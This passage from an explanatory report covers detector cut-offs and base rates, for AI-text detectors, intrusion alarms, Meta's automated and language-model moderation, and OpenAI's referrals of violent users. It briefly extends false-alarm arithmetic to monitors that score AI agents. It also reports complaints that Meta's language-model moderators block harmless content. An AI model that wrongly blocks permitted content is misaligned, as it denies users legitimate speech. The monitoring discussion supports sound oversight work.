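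The limit exists, but in these tests it was too low to explain high false positive rates. It could matter more where human and AI texts are more alike, which Garland expects with tightly specified tasks, such as a 500-word summary of a set article. Imitation may have a similar effect, since Pangram missed a quarter of the AI-written scientific passages in a real author's style. Garland's argument covers only detectors that judge a single text, so the limit doesn't apply to a university that collects drafts or earlier work.

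For practical purposes, Garland recommends that universities skip the distances and measure false positives directly. They would collect essays certain to be human-written from each group of students and each type of task, run the detector on them, and set cut-offs group by group. This can equalise false positive rates, but a higher cut-off for second-language writers means missing more AI-written essays in that group. Two students with the same score could also be treated differently because of their first language, which the university would have to record. The university could avoid this by raising the cut-off for everyone until the worst-affected group is within the cap, but the detector would then miss more AI-written essays overall.

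To be 95% confident that a group's false positive rate is below 0.5%, a university would have to test about 600 human-written essays from that group and find that none are flagged. Essays from before ChatGPT are the easiest to trust as human-written, but they were written by students who have since left, for tasks that the university may no longer set.

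## Base rates and how much a flag proves

How much a flag proves depends on the base rate as well as the cut-off, because both affect the share of flags that are wrong. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship.

### Bayes' rule in odds

Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N essays, the detector flags N × b × d that are AI-written and N × (1 − b) × f that are not. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged essay is AI-written:

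odds after a flag = b/(1 − b) × d/f.

The odds that an essay is AI-written after a flag equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the detector flags an AI-written essay as a human-written one. This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

The example detector from the first section has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so its likelihood ratio is 90. At that example's base rate of 20%, a flag raises the odds from 0.25 to 22.5, which gives the same 95.7% precision as before. The table applies the same detector to a million items at lower base rates.

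| Base rate | Guilty items flagged | Innocent items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 95.7% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In the last three rows nearly everything is innocent, so the number of false flags hardly changes while the number of true flags falls tenfold at each step. A flag in the third row is still strong evidence, raising the probability of guilt from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 12, but that is still far too low to justify an accusation.

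At that base rate, a detector that caught every guilty item would have a precision of 9.1%, hardly better than before. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 47%. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) gives a shortcut for such cases. When guilt is rare, the detection rate is high and most flags are false, precision is roughly the base rate divided by the false positive rate. The shortcut gives 10% for the third row and 1% for the fourth.

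The base rate should describe the group that the essay came from. If a student wrote an essay by hand in a supervised hall, a flag proves very little, even at a university where a fifth of coursework is AI-written. Other evidence multiplies the odds again. If invented references turn up in 10% of AI-written essays and 0.5% of human-written ones, finding some multiplies the odds by 20. That would raise the probability that the flagged essay in the third row is AI-written from 8.3% to 64%.

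Multiplying in this way is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether a person or an AI wrote the text. A second detector may not meet that condition. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, the detectors' false positives on human text were independent, but their misses on AI text overlapped, most of all between Pangram 4 and an open model from the same company, with a correlation of 0.43 on one benchmark. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimate of how common AI pages were, because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

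The table also assumes that the detection rate stays the same when guilty items become rarer. This is reasonable for a program with a fixed cut-off, but less so for people. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared radiologists' readings of mammograms in ordinary screening, where about 1% of cases were cancers, with their readings of a test set in which cancers were much more common. The radiologists missed a larger share of the cancers in ordinary screening. A reviewer checking for something rare may therefore be less reliable than in a trial with many positive cases.

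### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

Computer security deals with base rates even lower than those in the table. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies Bayes' rule to software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins. Its example is a hypothetical small site that each day produces 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

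Axelsson treats each group of ten records as one event, so the site has 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the software catches every intrusion and its false alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% are real. If the false alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real even with perfect detection, because the software raises about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones.

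One security officer might have time to check 100 alarms, but Axelsson expected the officer to start ignoring them long before that. He cited research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. He knew of no such experiments in computer security, so this step of his argument relies on an analogy.

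Axelsson then compared his requirement with published tests. A few systems came close, but several others had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. He did not conclude that the task was impossible, which he wrote would be as hard to prove as the opposite.

The low base rate also makes overall accuracy almost useless as a measure of a detection system. At Axelsson's site, a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of records correctly.

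A false alarm rate also needs a unit. At Axelsson's site, a rate of 1% per event would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. With only a couple of dozen users, a rate of 1% per user per day would produce one every few days. A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, states that acting on every signal is too costly and that ignoring them all makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies instead of acting on each alarm.

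### Correcting a score for a new base rate

A low base rate also changes what a score means. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a test set that is half AI-written, so that 90% of the documents it scores at 0.9 are AI-written. The odds that such a document is AI-written are 9 to 1. They were even before scoring, so the score multiplied them by 9. If only one essay in a hundred is AI-written, the same score raises the odds from 1/99 to 9/99, which is a probability of about 0.08.

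The general rule is to multiply the score's odds by the odds of the new base rate and divide by the odds of the old one.

| Score, calibrated at a 50% base rate | Probability at a 20% base rate | Probability at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.91 |

A university that considers a false accusation 19 times as bad as a miss should accuse only when the probability is above 0.95. At a base rate of 1%, this detector's score must be at least 0.9995 to reach that probability. Few test sets are large enough to check calibration at that level, where only about one document in 2,000 should be human-written.

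The correction assumes that only the mix of human-written and AI-written essays has changed, and that each kind of essay at the university looks like the same kind in the test set. It doesn't help if the students write in a style that is new to the detector.

### Estimating the base rate from the share flagged

Institutions seldom know their base rate, but they do know what share of items their detector flags. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to get from one to the other. Flags come from guilty items that the detector catches and innocent ones that it gets wrong, so

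share flagged = d × b + f × (1 − b).

Solving for b gives

b = (share flagged − f)/(d − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, from 1978. In the first section's example, the detector flagged 18.8% of essays, and (0.188 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) gives the true base rate of 20%.

Turnitin released its AI detector in April 2023, and by 14 May it had processed 38.5 million submissions. It scored 9.6% of them above 20%, according to the education news site K-12 Dive. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* reports that the company put the false positive rate above that mark at less than 1%, after a test on 800,000 papers from before ChatGPT. The detection rate in real use is unknown, so the table uses several possible rates. Its last column shows the results for a hypothetical false positive rate of 3%. Turnitin acknowledged at the time that results in real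 use differed from those in its laboratory.

| Assumed detection rate | Estimated base rate if f = 1% | Estimated base rate if f = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| 85% | 10.2% | 8.0% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 17.6% | 14.0% |
| 30% | 29.7% | 24.4% |

Turnitin's own tests that year found a detection rate of about 84%, which implies that roughly a tenth of submissions were AI-written. If students edited their AI drafts enough to lower the detection rate to 30%, the true share was nearly three times as high.

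The precision of the flags, however, hardly depends on the detection rate here. False flags make up f × (1 − b) of all submissions, which can't be more than f. With a false positive rate of 1%, at most 385,000 of the 3.7 million flags were false, or 10.4%. Across the whole middle column of the table, the proportion stays between 7% and 10%. With a false positive rate of 3%, up to 31% of the flags could have been false. An institution can therefore calculate the maximum share of its flags that are false by dividing its false positive rate by the share of submissions it flags, even if it doesn't know how much AI writing it misses.

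The ceiling applies to the whole pool of submissions and can be far too low for part of it. If the detector flags only 1% of the essays in a course, all of those flags may be false.

The Rogan-Gladen estimate becomes unreliable when the detection rate d and the false positive rate f are close together, because it divides by their difference, d − f, known as Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small J can make the estimate very uncertain. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge looked for defects in the work of AI agents that handle transactions, and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true share of defective cases could be from 29% to 56%. The paper presents even that range as a rough illustration, because it measured detection by kind of defect and not turn by turn. In the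 paper's main batch the judge flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a base rate from that result.

The formula gives a negative answer when the share flagged is below the false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets the estimate to zero in that case. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from scientific reviews were similar, and took the false positive rate to be 3.2%, based on 3 errors in 94 dissimilar pairs. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 9%. If the model labeled 5% of the pairs in a large collection as similar, the corrected figure could be anywhere from zero to about 5%.

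A detector's false positive rate can be measured on texts old enough to be human-written, but there is no equally simple way to measure its detection rate. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which estimates how many preprints are AI-written, takes the false positive rate from papers of 2020 to 2022 and assumes that the detectors catch all AI-written text. If they miss any, its estimates are too low.

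Running two detectors on the same texts can at least put an upper limit on the detection rate of the one that flags fewer. Of the 2025 applicants that Isley and colleagues studied, GPTZero labeled 56.1% "AI" with high confidence, and Pangram labeled 45.9% "AI". Subtracting average false positive rates of about 0.9% and 0.4% leaves 55.2% and 45.5%. If both labels are meant to find the same applicants, Pangram caught at most about 82% of them, even if GPTZero caught them all.

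### One student, forty essays

So far each flag has concerned a single essay, but a university may screen everything that a student writes over a degree. If an honest essay has a probability p of a false flag and the errors are independent, n essays all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag across 40 human-written essays is 33%. That chance falls to 18% at a rate of 0.5% and to 4% at 0.1%. The same calculation applies to any monitor that scores an AI agent at every step of a task.

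Errors on one student's essays are unlikely to be independent, since the student's style carries over from one to the next. An honest student still gets 0.4 false flags on average, but the flags fall on fewer students. Suppose 5% of students have a style that the detector flags 20% of the time, and it never flags the others. The overall false-flag rate is still 1%, but only about 5% of students ever get a false flag, and they get eight each on average.

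Independence also matters when a panel sees a second flag. If errors are independent, the second flag multiplies the odds by another factor of 90, but for a student in the unlucky 5%, the factor is only 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. A panel that doesn't know which kind of student it is judging could easily mistake a quirk of style for overwhelming proof.

Indirect evidence suggests that detector errors depend on writing style. Schnell reports that in the 2023 test by Liang and colleagues, all seven detectors flagged the same 18 of 91 human-written TOEFL essays. The average false positive rate was 61.3%, so if the detectors' errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three of the same essays at most. The 18 essays had especially predictable wording. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of all 91 essays, the average false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

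In *Style as a Confound*, simple detectors that rely on word statistics flagged at least 99.8% of documents that non-native writers wrote between 2018 and 2022. A writer flagged once by such a detector can expect it to flag nearly every later document. A better method, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged 25.2% of the documents, and 31.6% after professional editing. A university would need to know how often the same student is flagged from essay to essay, but neither study followed individual students.

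### Experiments on base-rate neglect

The arithmetic is simple, but people often get it wrong. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards concluded that people revise their beliefs roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, but too cautiously. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky disagreed, writing in 1972 that man "is not Bayesian at all" when he evaluates evidence, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage recount. Kahneman and Tversky's research programme led many psychologists to believe that people systematically neglect base rates.

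One of their best-known tests is the cab problem. In a city where 15 of 100 cabs are blue, a witness says that a cab was blue. The witness is right 80% of the time, saying "blue" for 12 of the 15 blue cabs but also for 17 of the 85 others. The probability that the cab was blue is therefore 12/(12 + 17), or 41%, and anyone who answers 80% has ignored the base rate.

Doctors make similar mistakes. In a problem that David Eddy described in 1982, 1% of women screened have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. The probability of cancer after a positive test is 7.8%, but 95 of 100 physicians put it between 70% and 80%.

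In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked staff at Harvard Medical School a shorter question. If a disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%, how likely is it that someone who tests positive has the disease? The expected answer is 2%. When researchers repeated the question in 2014, 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The question is slightly unfair because it leaves out the detection rate, and the answer is 2% only if the test catches nearly everyone who has the disease.

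Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that people got these problems wrong partly because of their format. They rewrote the problems in natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as a person might meet them. Out of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. There is no need to account for the base rate separately, because the counts already include it.

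Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, on 15 problems that called for Bayesian reasoning. Each student solved every problem in two of four versions, a week apart. A solution counted as Bayesian only if the answer was correct to the nearest percentage point and the student's written working showed a valid method. When the problems gave probabilities, 16% of solutions were Bayesian in the standard version and 28% in a shorter one. When they gave natural frequencies, the figures rose to 46% and 50%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) later reported that 46% of physicians' answers were Bayesian when the problems used frequencies.

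The students' most common mistake was to stop after multiplying the base rate by the detection rate, which uses the base rate but ignores the false positives. The next most common was to give the detection rate as the answer, which ignores the base rate. A low score on these problems is therefore weaker evidence of base-rate neglect than it seems.

Later research found a smaller benefit from natural frequencies. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an early version of a meta-analysis, covered 90 effects from 30 papers and confirmed that the format helps. In the final version, people solved on average 4% of problems stated in probabilities and 24% of those stated in natural frequencies. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) examined why most people still fail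 and found that many participants turned the frequencies back into probabilities, the format they knew from school, and so lost the advantage.

Medical training alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems stated in percentages. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of answers were wrong. When scores also took confidence into account, physicians did not do significantly better than students, although senior physicians did better than junior ones. The average score was negative, which means people were often confident in their wrong answers.

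### How far the neglect goes

Some researchers think the literature exaggerates people's failure at Bayesian reasoning. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* argues that the evidence doesn't show a general inability to reason this way. In a study it cites, 21% of 160 gynaecologists solved a mammography problem stated in probabilities, and 87% could solve it after learning to translate probabilities into natural frequencies. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, point out that training and diagrams help with probabilities too, and that people who are good with numbers generally do better. They see Bayesian reasoning as a learnable skill.

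Doctors may also do better at work than on written problems. *Pretest expectations strongly influence interpretation of abnormal laboratory results and further management* followed physicians as they ordered tests for their own patients. When they had thought disease unlikely, they tended to treat abnormal results as normal and take no further action. The physicians did take their expectations into account, though the study can't show whether they gave them the right weight.

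The expectations may be wrong. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants overestimated the probability of disease in common scenarios even before any test. An instructor who believes that half the class is cheating could also be overestimating before running a detector. If so, applying Bayes' rule correctly would still give too high a probability of guilt.

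Studies of how base rates affect people's interpretation of AI detectors' flags are hard to find. The closest recent experiment, reported in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), used an AI disease classifier. Forty-six people in the UK read lists of symptoms and chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever. They then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe.

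Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers took this as a sign that participants were accounting for dengue's rarity. That seems generous, since the symptoms were not specific to any of the three diseases and participants had read of only six locally acquired dengue cases in Europe. Compared with advice from a balanced model, advice from a model trained on too many dengue cases doubled the odds of choosing dengue. Participants who used the biased model also chose dengue more often as the trials went on, even before they saw the advice for each case.

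Language models can also give base rates the wrong weight. *Represented but misread* (2026) told models what share of a set of texts was AI-written and asked them to judge whether individual texts were. Base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, shifted their judgements by only 6 to 51% of the amount that Bayes' rule implies. After further training, models in five of the six families tested shifted too far, by an amount that depended on how the base rate was worded.

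## Automatic action and human review on large platforms

Facebook and Instagram users produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content a quarter, too many for people to review, so software has to settle most cases alone. Meta, which owns both platforms, uses two systems. One predicts whether a post breaks a particular rule, such as the ban on hate speech. The other, which Meta (2022) calls its enforcement technology, acts on that prediction by deleting the post, demoting it so that fewer people see it, sending it to human reviewers or leaving it alone.

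Because the systems are separate, Meta can change what happens to a post without changing its score. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes two cut-offs that platforms have used for hate speech. A score above the lower cut-off can send a post to a human reviewer, and only a very high score removes it automatically. The posts in between fall in the undecided band of Chow's rule, and reviewers decide them. Instead of removing a graphic image, a platform may cover it with a warning screen that users can click through.

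Some enforcement relies on matching instead. Once Meta has found that a post breaks a rule, its software looks for copies and near copies and acts on those too. This works well against content that spreads unchanged, but if the first verdict was wrong, the software repeats the mistake on every copy it finds. Near copies can also differ from the original in ways that matter. Meta gives the example of a misleading headline about public health that became accurate when two small words changed, a difference that is easy for people to spot but hard for software to detect.

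### The review queue

Meta's reviewers used to spend most of their time on content that users had reported, and often read posts that were minor or clearly harmless. In an explanation updated in November 2024, Meta lists three factors that now determine what reviewers read first: how severe the possible harm is, how quickly the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

Meta's explanation doesn't include the weights, but multiplying the factors shows how they can conflict. Suppose a possible death threat has a 30% chance of breaking the rules and a mild insult has a 90% chance. Each will reach 1,000 people, and a real threat does 20 times as much harm per view as an insult. The expected harm is 0.3 × 20 × 1,000 = 6,000 units for the threat and 0.9 × 1 × 1,000 = 900 for the insult. By this measure, reviewers should read the threat first, even though it probably doesn't break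 the rules.

The length of the queue matters as much as its order. Suppose a platform removes posts that score 0.95 or more, sends those between 0.6 and 0.95 to reviewers, and leaves the rest up. The reviewers can read 5,000 posts a day, start with the highest scores and never make a mistake. On a normal day, 2,000 posts score 0.95 or more, and 3% of them are harmless. Another 2,500 score between 0.8 and 0.95, and 88% of those break the rules. A further 2,500 score between 0.6 and 0.8, and 68% of those break the rules. Then the number of posts doubles, while the mix stays the same.

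| | Normal day | Double volume, same cut-offs | Double volume, automatic removal from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed automatically | 2,000 | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Read by reviewers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Removed after review | 3,900 | 4,400 | 3,400 |
| Harmless posts removed | 60 | 120 | 720 |
| Violating posts left unread in the queue | 0 | 3,400 | 0 |

With the same cut-offs, reviewers on the busy day only get down to posts scoring 0.8, so posts scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 stay up unread. The platform's removal statistics would still look good, because it removed 8,400 posts instead of 5,900 and 98.6% of the removals were correct.

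If the platform lowers its automatic cut-off to 0.8 instead, the reviewers have time for everything below that. The platform then catches the 3,400 violating posts but wrongly removes 600 more harmless ones. Leaving the 3,400 up is better only if a wrongful removal is more than 5.7 times as bad as a missed violation.

### Meta raises its cut-offs

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali). Meta had used the filters to look for any violation, but would now focus them on illegal content and severe violations and wait for a user's report before acting on lesser ones. It also relaxed some of its rules on hate speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States.

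According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large spam attacks. It then switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the cut-offs of others and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

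By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75% on a weekly basis. Removals also fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* (2025). Users appealed less often and Meta restored less content, as expected when it removes less.

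If a platform halves both its removals and its mistakes, its precision stays the same, so a fall in mistakes doesn't by itself show that Meta's systems became more accurate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's first global precision figures, which were more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. The December 2024 estimate implied a precision of 80 to 90%, so Instagram's precision may not have improved. The comparison is rough because the earlier estimate left out the large spam attacks.

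To measure precision, Meta's staff label a sample of the content it has acted on and calculate the share that broke the rules. Meta's *Precision* explains that two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements, and that the figure covers most but not all enforcement actions.

Average precision can also be high when results for a rare violation are poor. According to Meta's *False Positive Volume*, the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of Facebook content each quarter for spam, but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. If 300 million spam removals were 92% correct and 8 million removals for violence were only 60% correct, overall precision would still be 91%. Meta therefore estimates wrongful removals separately for each kind of violation, then adds up the estimates.

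### What the figures leave out

Precision is calculated only from removals, so it doesn't measure how much Meta misses. For example, two platforms might each have 1,000 violating posts. If one removes 100 of them and 10 harmless posts, and the other removes 900 and 90 harmless posts, both have a precision of 91%, but the first catches 10% of its violating posts and the second catches 90%.

Meta's closest measure of what it misses is prevalence, the share of content views that go to violating content, which it estimates by labelling samples. The table shows the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook over time, based on Meta's reports, including *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

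| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in reviewer training and workflow, which affect how samples are labelled |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

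Prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half, and at least some of the rise came from the new policy. Meta attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes and took steps to limit it. The rest of the rise is hard to attribute because Meta changed how it labels samples at about the same time. The prevalence of most other kinds of violation stayed about the same.

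Prevalence is also an imperfect substitute for a detection rate. It depends on how much violating content people post and how widely the platform spreads it, as well as on how much the company catches. A threat that only its target sees barely affects the figure. Relaxing a rule also lowers prevalence, because content the rule now permits no longer counts.

### Whether Meta was right to change

If the December 2024 estimate was correct, Meta was wrongly removing hundreds of thousands of pieces of content a day. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, was encouraged by Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many mistakes, and pointed to reports that the company had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. Wrongful removals also count toward the repeated violations that can lead to posting restrictions or a disabled account.

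Critics mostly accepted that Meta made too many mistakes but objected to its remedy. EFF wanted Meta to fix the mistakes carefully, including through better language coverage, without simply allowing more hateful speech. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas. That forecast, based on the new policy, looks too pessimistic, since Meta still removed 3.4 million hateful posts in the first quarter of 2025. Social Media Today complained that Meta was choosing to leave up harmful content that its systems could detect.

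That complaint is fair, but any cut-off above zero leaves up some content that a system could have flagged. A high cut-off is easy to defend for minor insults but harder to defend for bullying, where waiting for a report means that someone has probably already been harmed. Meta seems to accept this for teenagers, since it still hides bullying from them without waiting for reports. Meta has not published a detection rate, so nobody outside the company can say how many violating posts stayed up for each wrongful removal it avoided.

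Raising the cut-off also prevents only the mistakes that score below the new cut-off. In *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, the Oversight Board, an independent body of experts that reviews Meta's decisions, describes a classifier's removal of an Instagram picture that showed breast cancer symptoms and uncovered nipples. Meta's rules allowed nudity for medical purposes, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the picture. The classifier may have been right that the picture contained nudity, in which case a higher cut-off would not have prevented the removal.

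Meta improved its software's ability to recognise context, including text in images. Over 30 days in early 2023, this helped Meta send 2,500 pieces of content to human reviewers instead of removing them, as it previously would have.

The Oversight Board also found that Meta had wrongly left harmful content up. One Polish post encouraged transgender people to kill themselves by pairing a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with a phrase about curtains that hang themselves. Meta's automated systems failed to detect the coded meaning. The Board warned that such failures affect both enforcement and human review, because automation also decides which posts reviewers see first.

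### Error rates and their denominators

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must break down the accuracy figures by official EU language. Meta (2025) reports separately for Facebook under the Act.

An error rate is useful only if readers know its denominator. In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals were mistakes, but those mistakes amounted to fewer than one in 1,000 pieces of content. The first figure is one minus precision, and the second is close to the false positive rate because nearly all content is harmless. Kayyali warns that a company advertising a "99% accurate" classifier could mean any of several measures.

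According to Kayyali, leaked documents from 2020 state that Facebook's algorithms for finding terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This is much more likely to mean that 77% of the Arabic posts they deleted were harmless than that they deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, which is the literal reading. According to a separate document, automation removed only 0.2% of hate speech in Afghanistan. Such figures for the share of harmful content detected are rare.

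Even a detailed European report could miss problems like these, because neither Arabic nor the main languages of Afghanistan are official EU languages.

### Language models replace reviewers

Meta has also begun to replace human reviewers with language models. In early 2025, it was using the models to take posts that were very likely to be harmless out of the review queue. This adds another cut-off, and no person reads the posts that fall below it, even though an earlier system flagged them.

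By 2026, language models had taken over half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned for them to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. People familiar with the plans said the main motive was to help pay for Meta's investments in AI, but Meta denies this.

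In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. The 13% is relative to the reviewers' error rate, so without that rate it is impossible to know how often the models are wrong. If reviewers get 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, for example, the models get 87 wrong. Some employees complained that the company was moving too quickly and lacked adequate ways to measure the models' performance, and that the models blocked or hid harmless content. heise online reports that Meta rejects the criticism.

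The published figures give some support to Meta's view. At the end of June 2026, precision averaged about 92% on Instagram, up from more than 87% in the third quarter of 2025. On Facebook it was about 91%, almost unchanged. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% in six months.

That fall is harder to interpret because Meta now also uses AI to measure prevalence. In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the change. If similar models moderate posts and label the samples, they may make the same mistakes. A model that misses a coded threat would leave the post up and count it as harmless, so prevalence would look lower than it is. Meta could check for this by having people label some of the same samples.

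The models were trained partly on human reviewers' decisions on appeals, so they may reproduce the reviewers' mistakes. Meta reportedly used Google's Gemini at first, then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. Any cut-offs tuned to Gemini's output would need to be rechecked.

### Banning a user or calling the police

AI companies face a similar choice when their users appear dangerous, but the possible actions are more serious. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT conversations. Classifiers and other automated tools flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If OpenAI concludes that there is an "imminent and credible risk" to others, it notifies the police.

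A ban requires evidence that the user broke the company's rules. A conversation can provide that evidence without making clear what the user may do next, which is what a referral to the police depends on.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026, the user became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack killed eight people and injured about 25 others, and the 18-year-old suspect then killed herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight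 Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

The classifier flagged the account and the review led to a ban, but the case did not meet the last cut-off. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. The ban achieved little because the suspect opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

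Who made the decision is in dispute. People who were at the school during the shooting allege in lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies that public relations played any part or that the executive who leads that team was involved. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, and the province's attorney general said the company had refused to share the suspect's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without those chats, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI applied its own criteria reasonably.

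OpenAI has since relaxed the criteria so that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the account. She also promised that it would regularly reassess the thresholds its automated systems use to detect possible violence.

Looser criteria will produce more false alarms. Suppose reviewers examine 10,000 accounts that describe violence, and ten belong to people who will carry out an attack. If the criteria catch eight of the ten and also 5% of the others, OpenAI makes about 508 referrals, of which eight, or 1.6%, are correct. That rate is far too low to justify punishment, but it may be high enough to justify a police inquiry. If missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary inquiry, the cost rule justifies a referral whenever the probability of an attack is above about 0.1%. The harms of unnecessary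 inquiries include the loss of privacy for about 500 people and the risk that a police visit goes badly wrong.

OpenAI can use milder measures in less certain cases. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that ChatGPT will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no violent intent, and that OpenAI can end chats in which a user fixates on violence.

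The 200 referrals were reported without an earlier figure for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the new criteria have increased the number. By comparison, OpenAI made 126,597 child-safety reports to a US clearing house in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they find, whereas OpenAI sets its own criteria for reporting possible violence. It plans to publish regular reports on its referrals from early 2027. To calculate the referrals' precision, OpenAI would need to learn from the police what each inquiry found, and it may be hard to tell an inquiry that prevented an attack from one that was unnecessary.

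## How detector results are shown and worded for fact-checkers and other readers

Platforms can act on a score without showing it to anyone, but teachers, journalists and newsletter readers see the scores, usually as percentages, and have to interpret them before acting on them.

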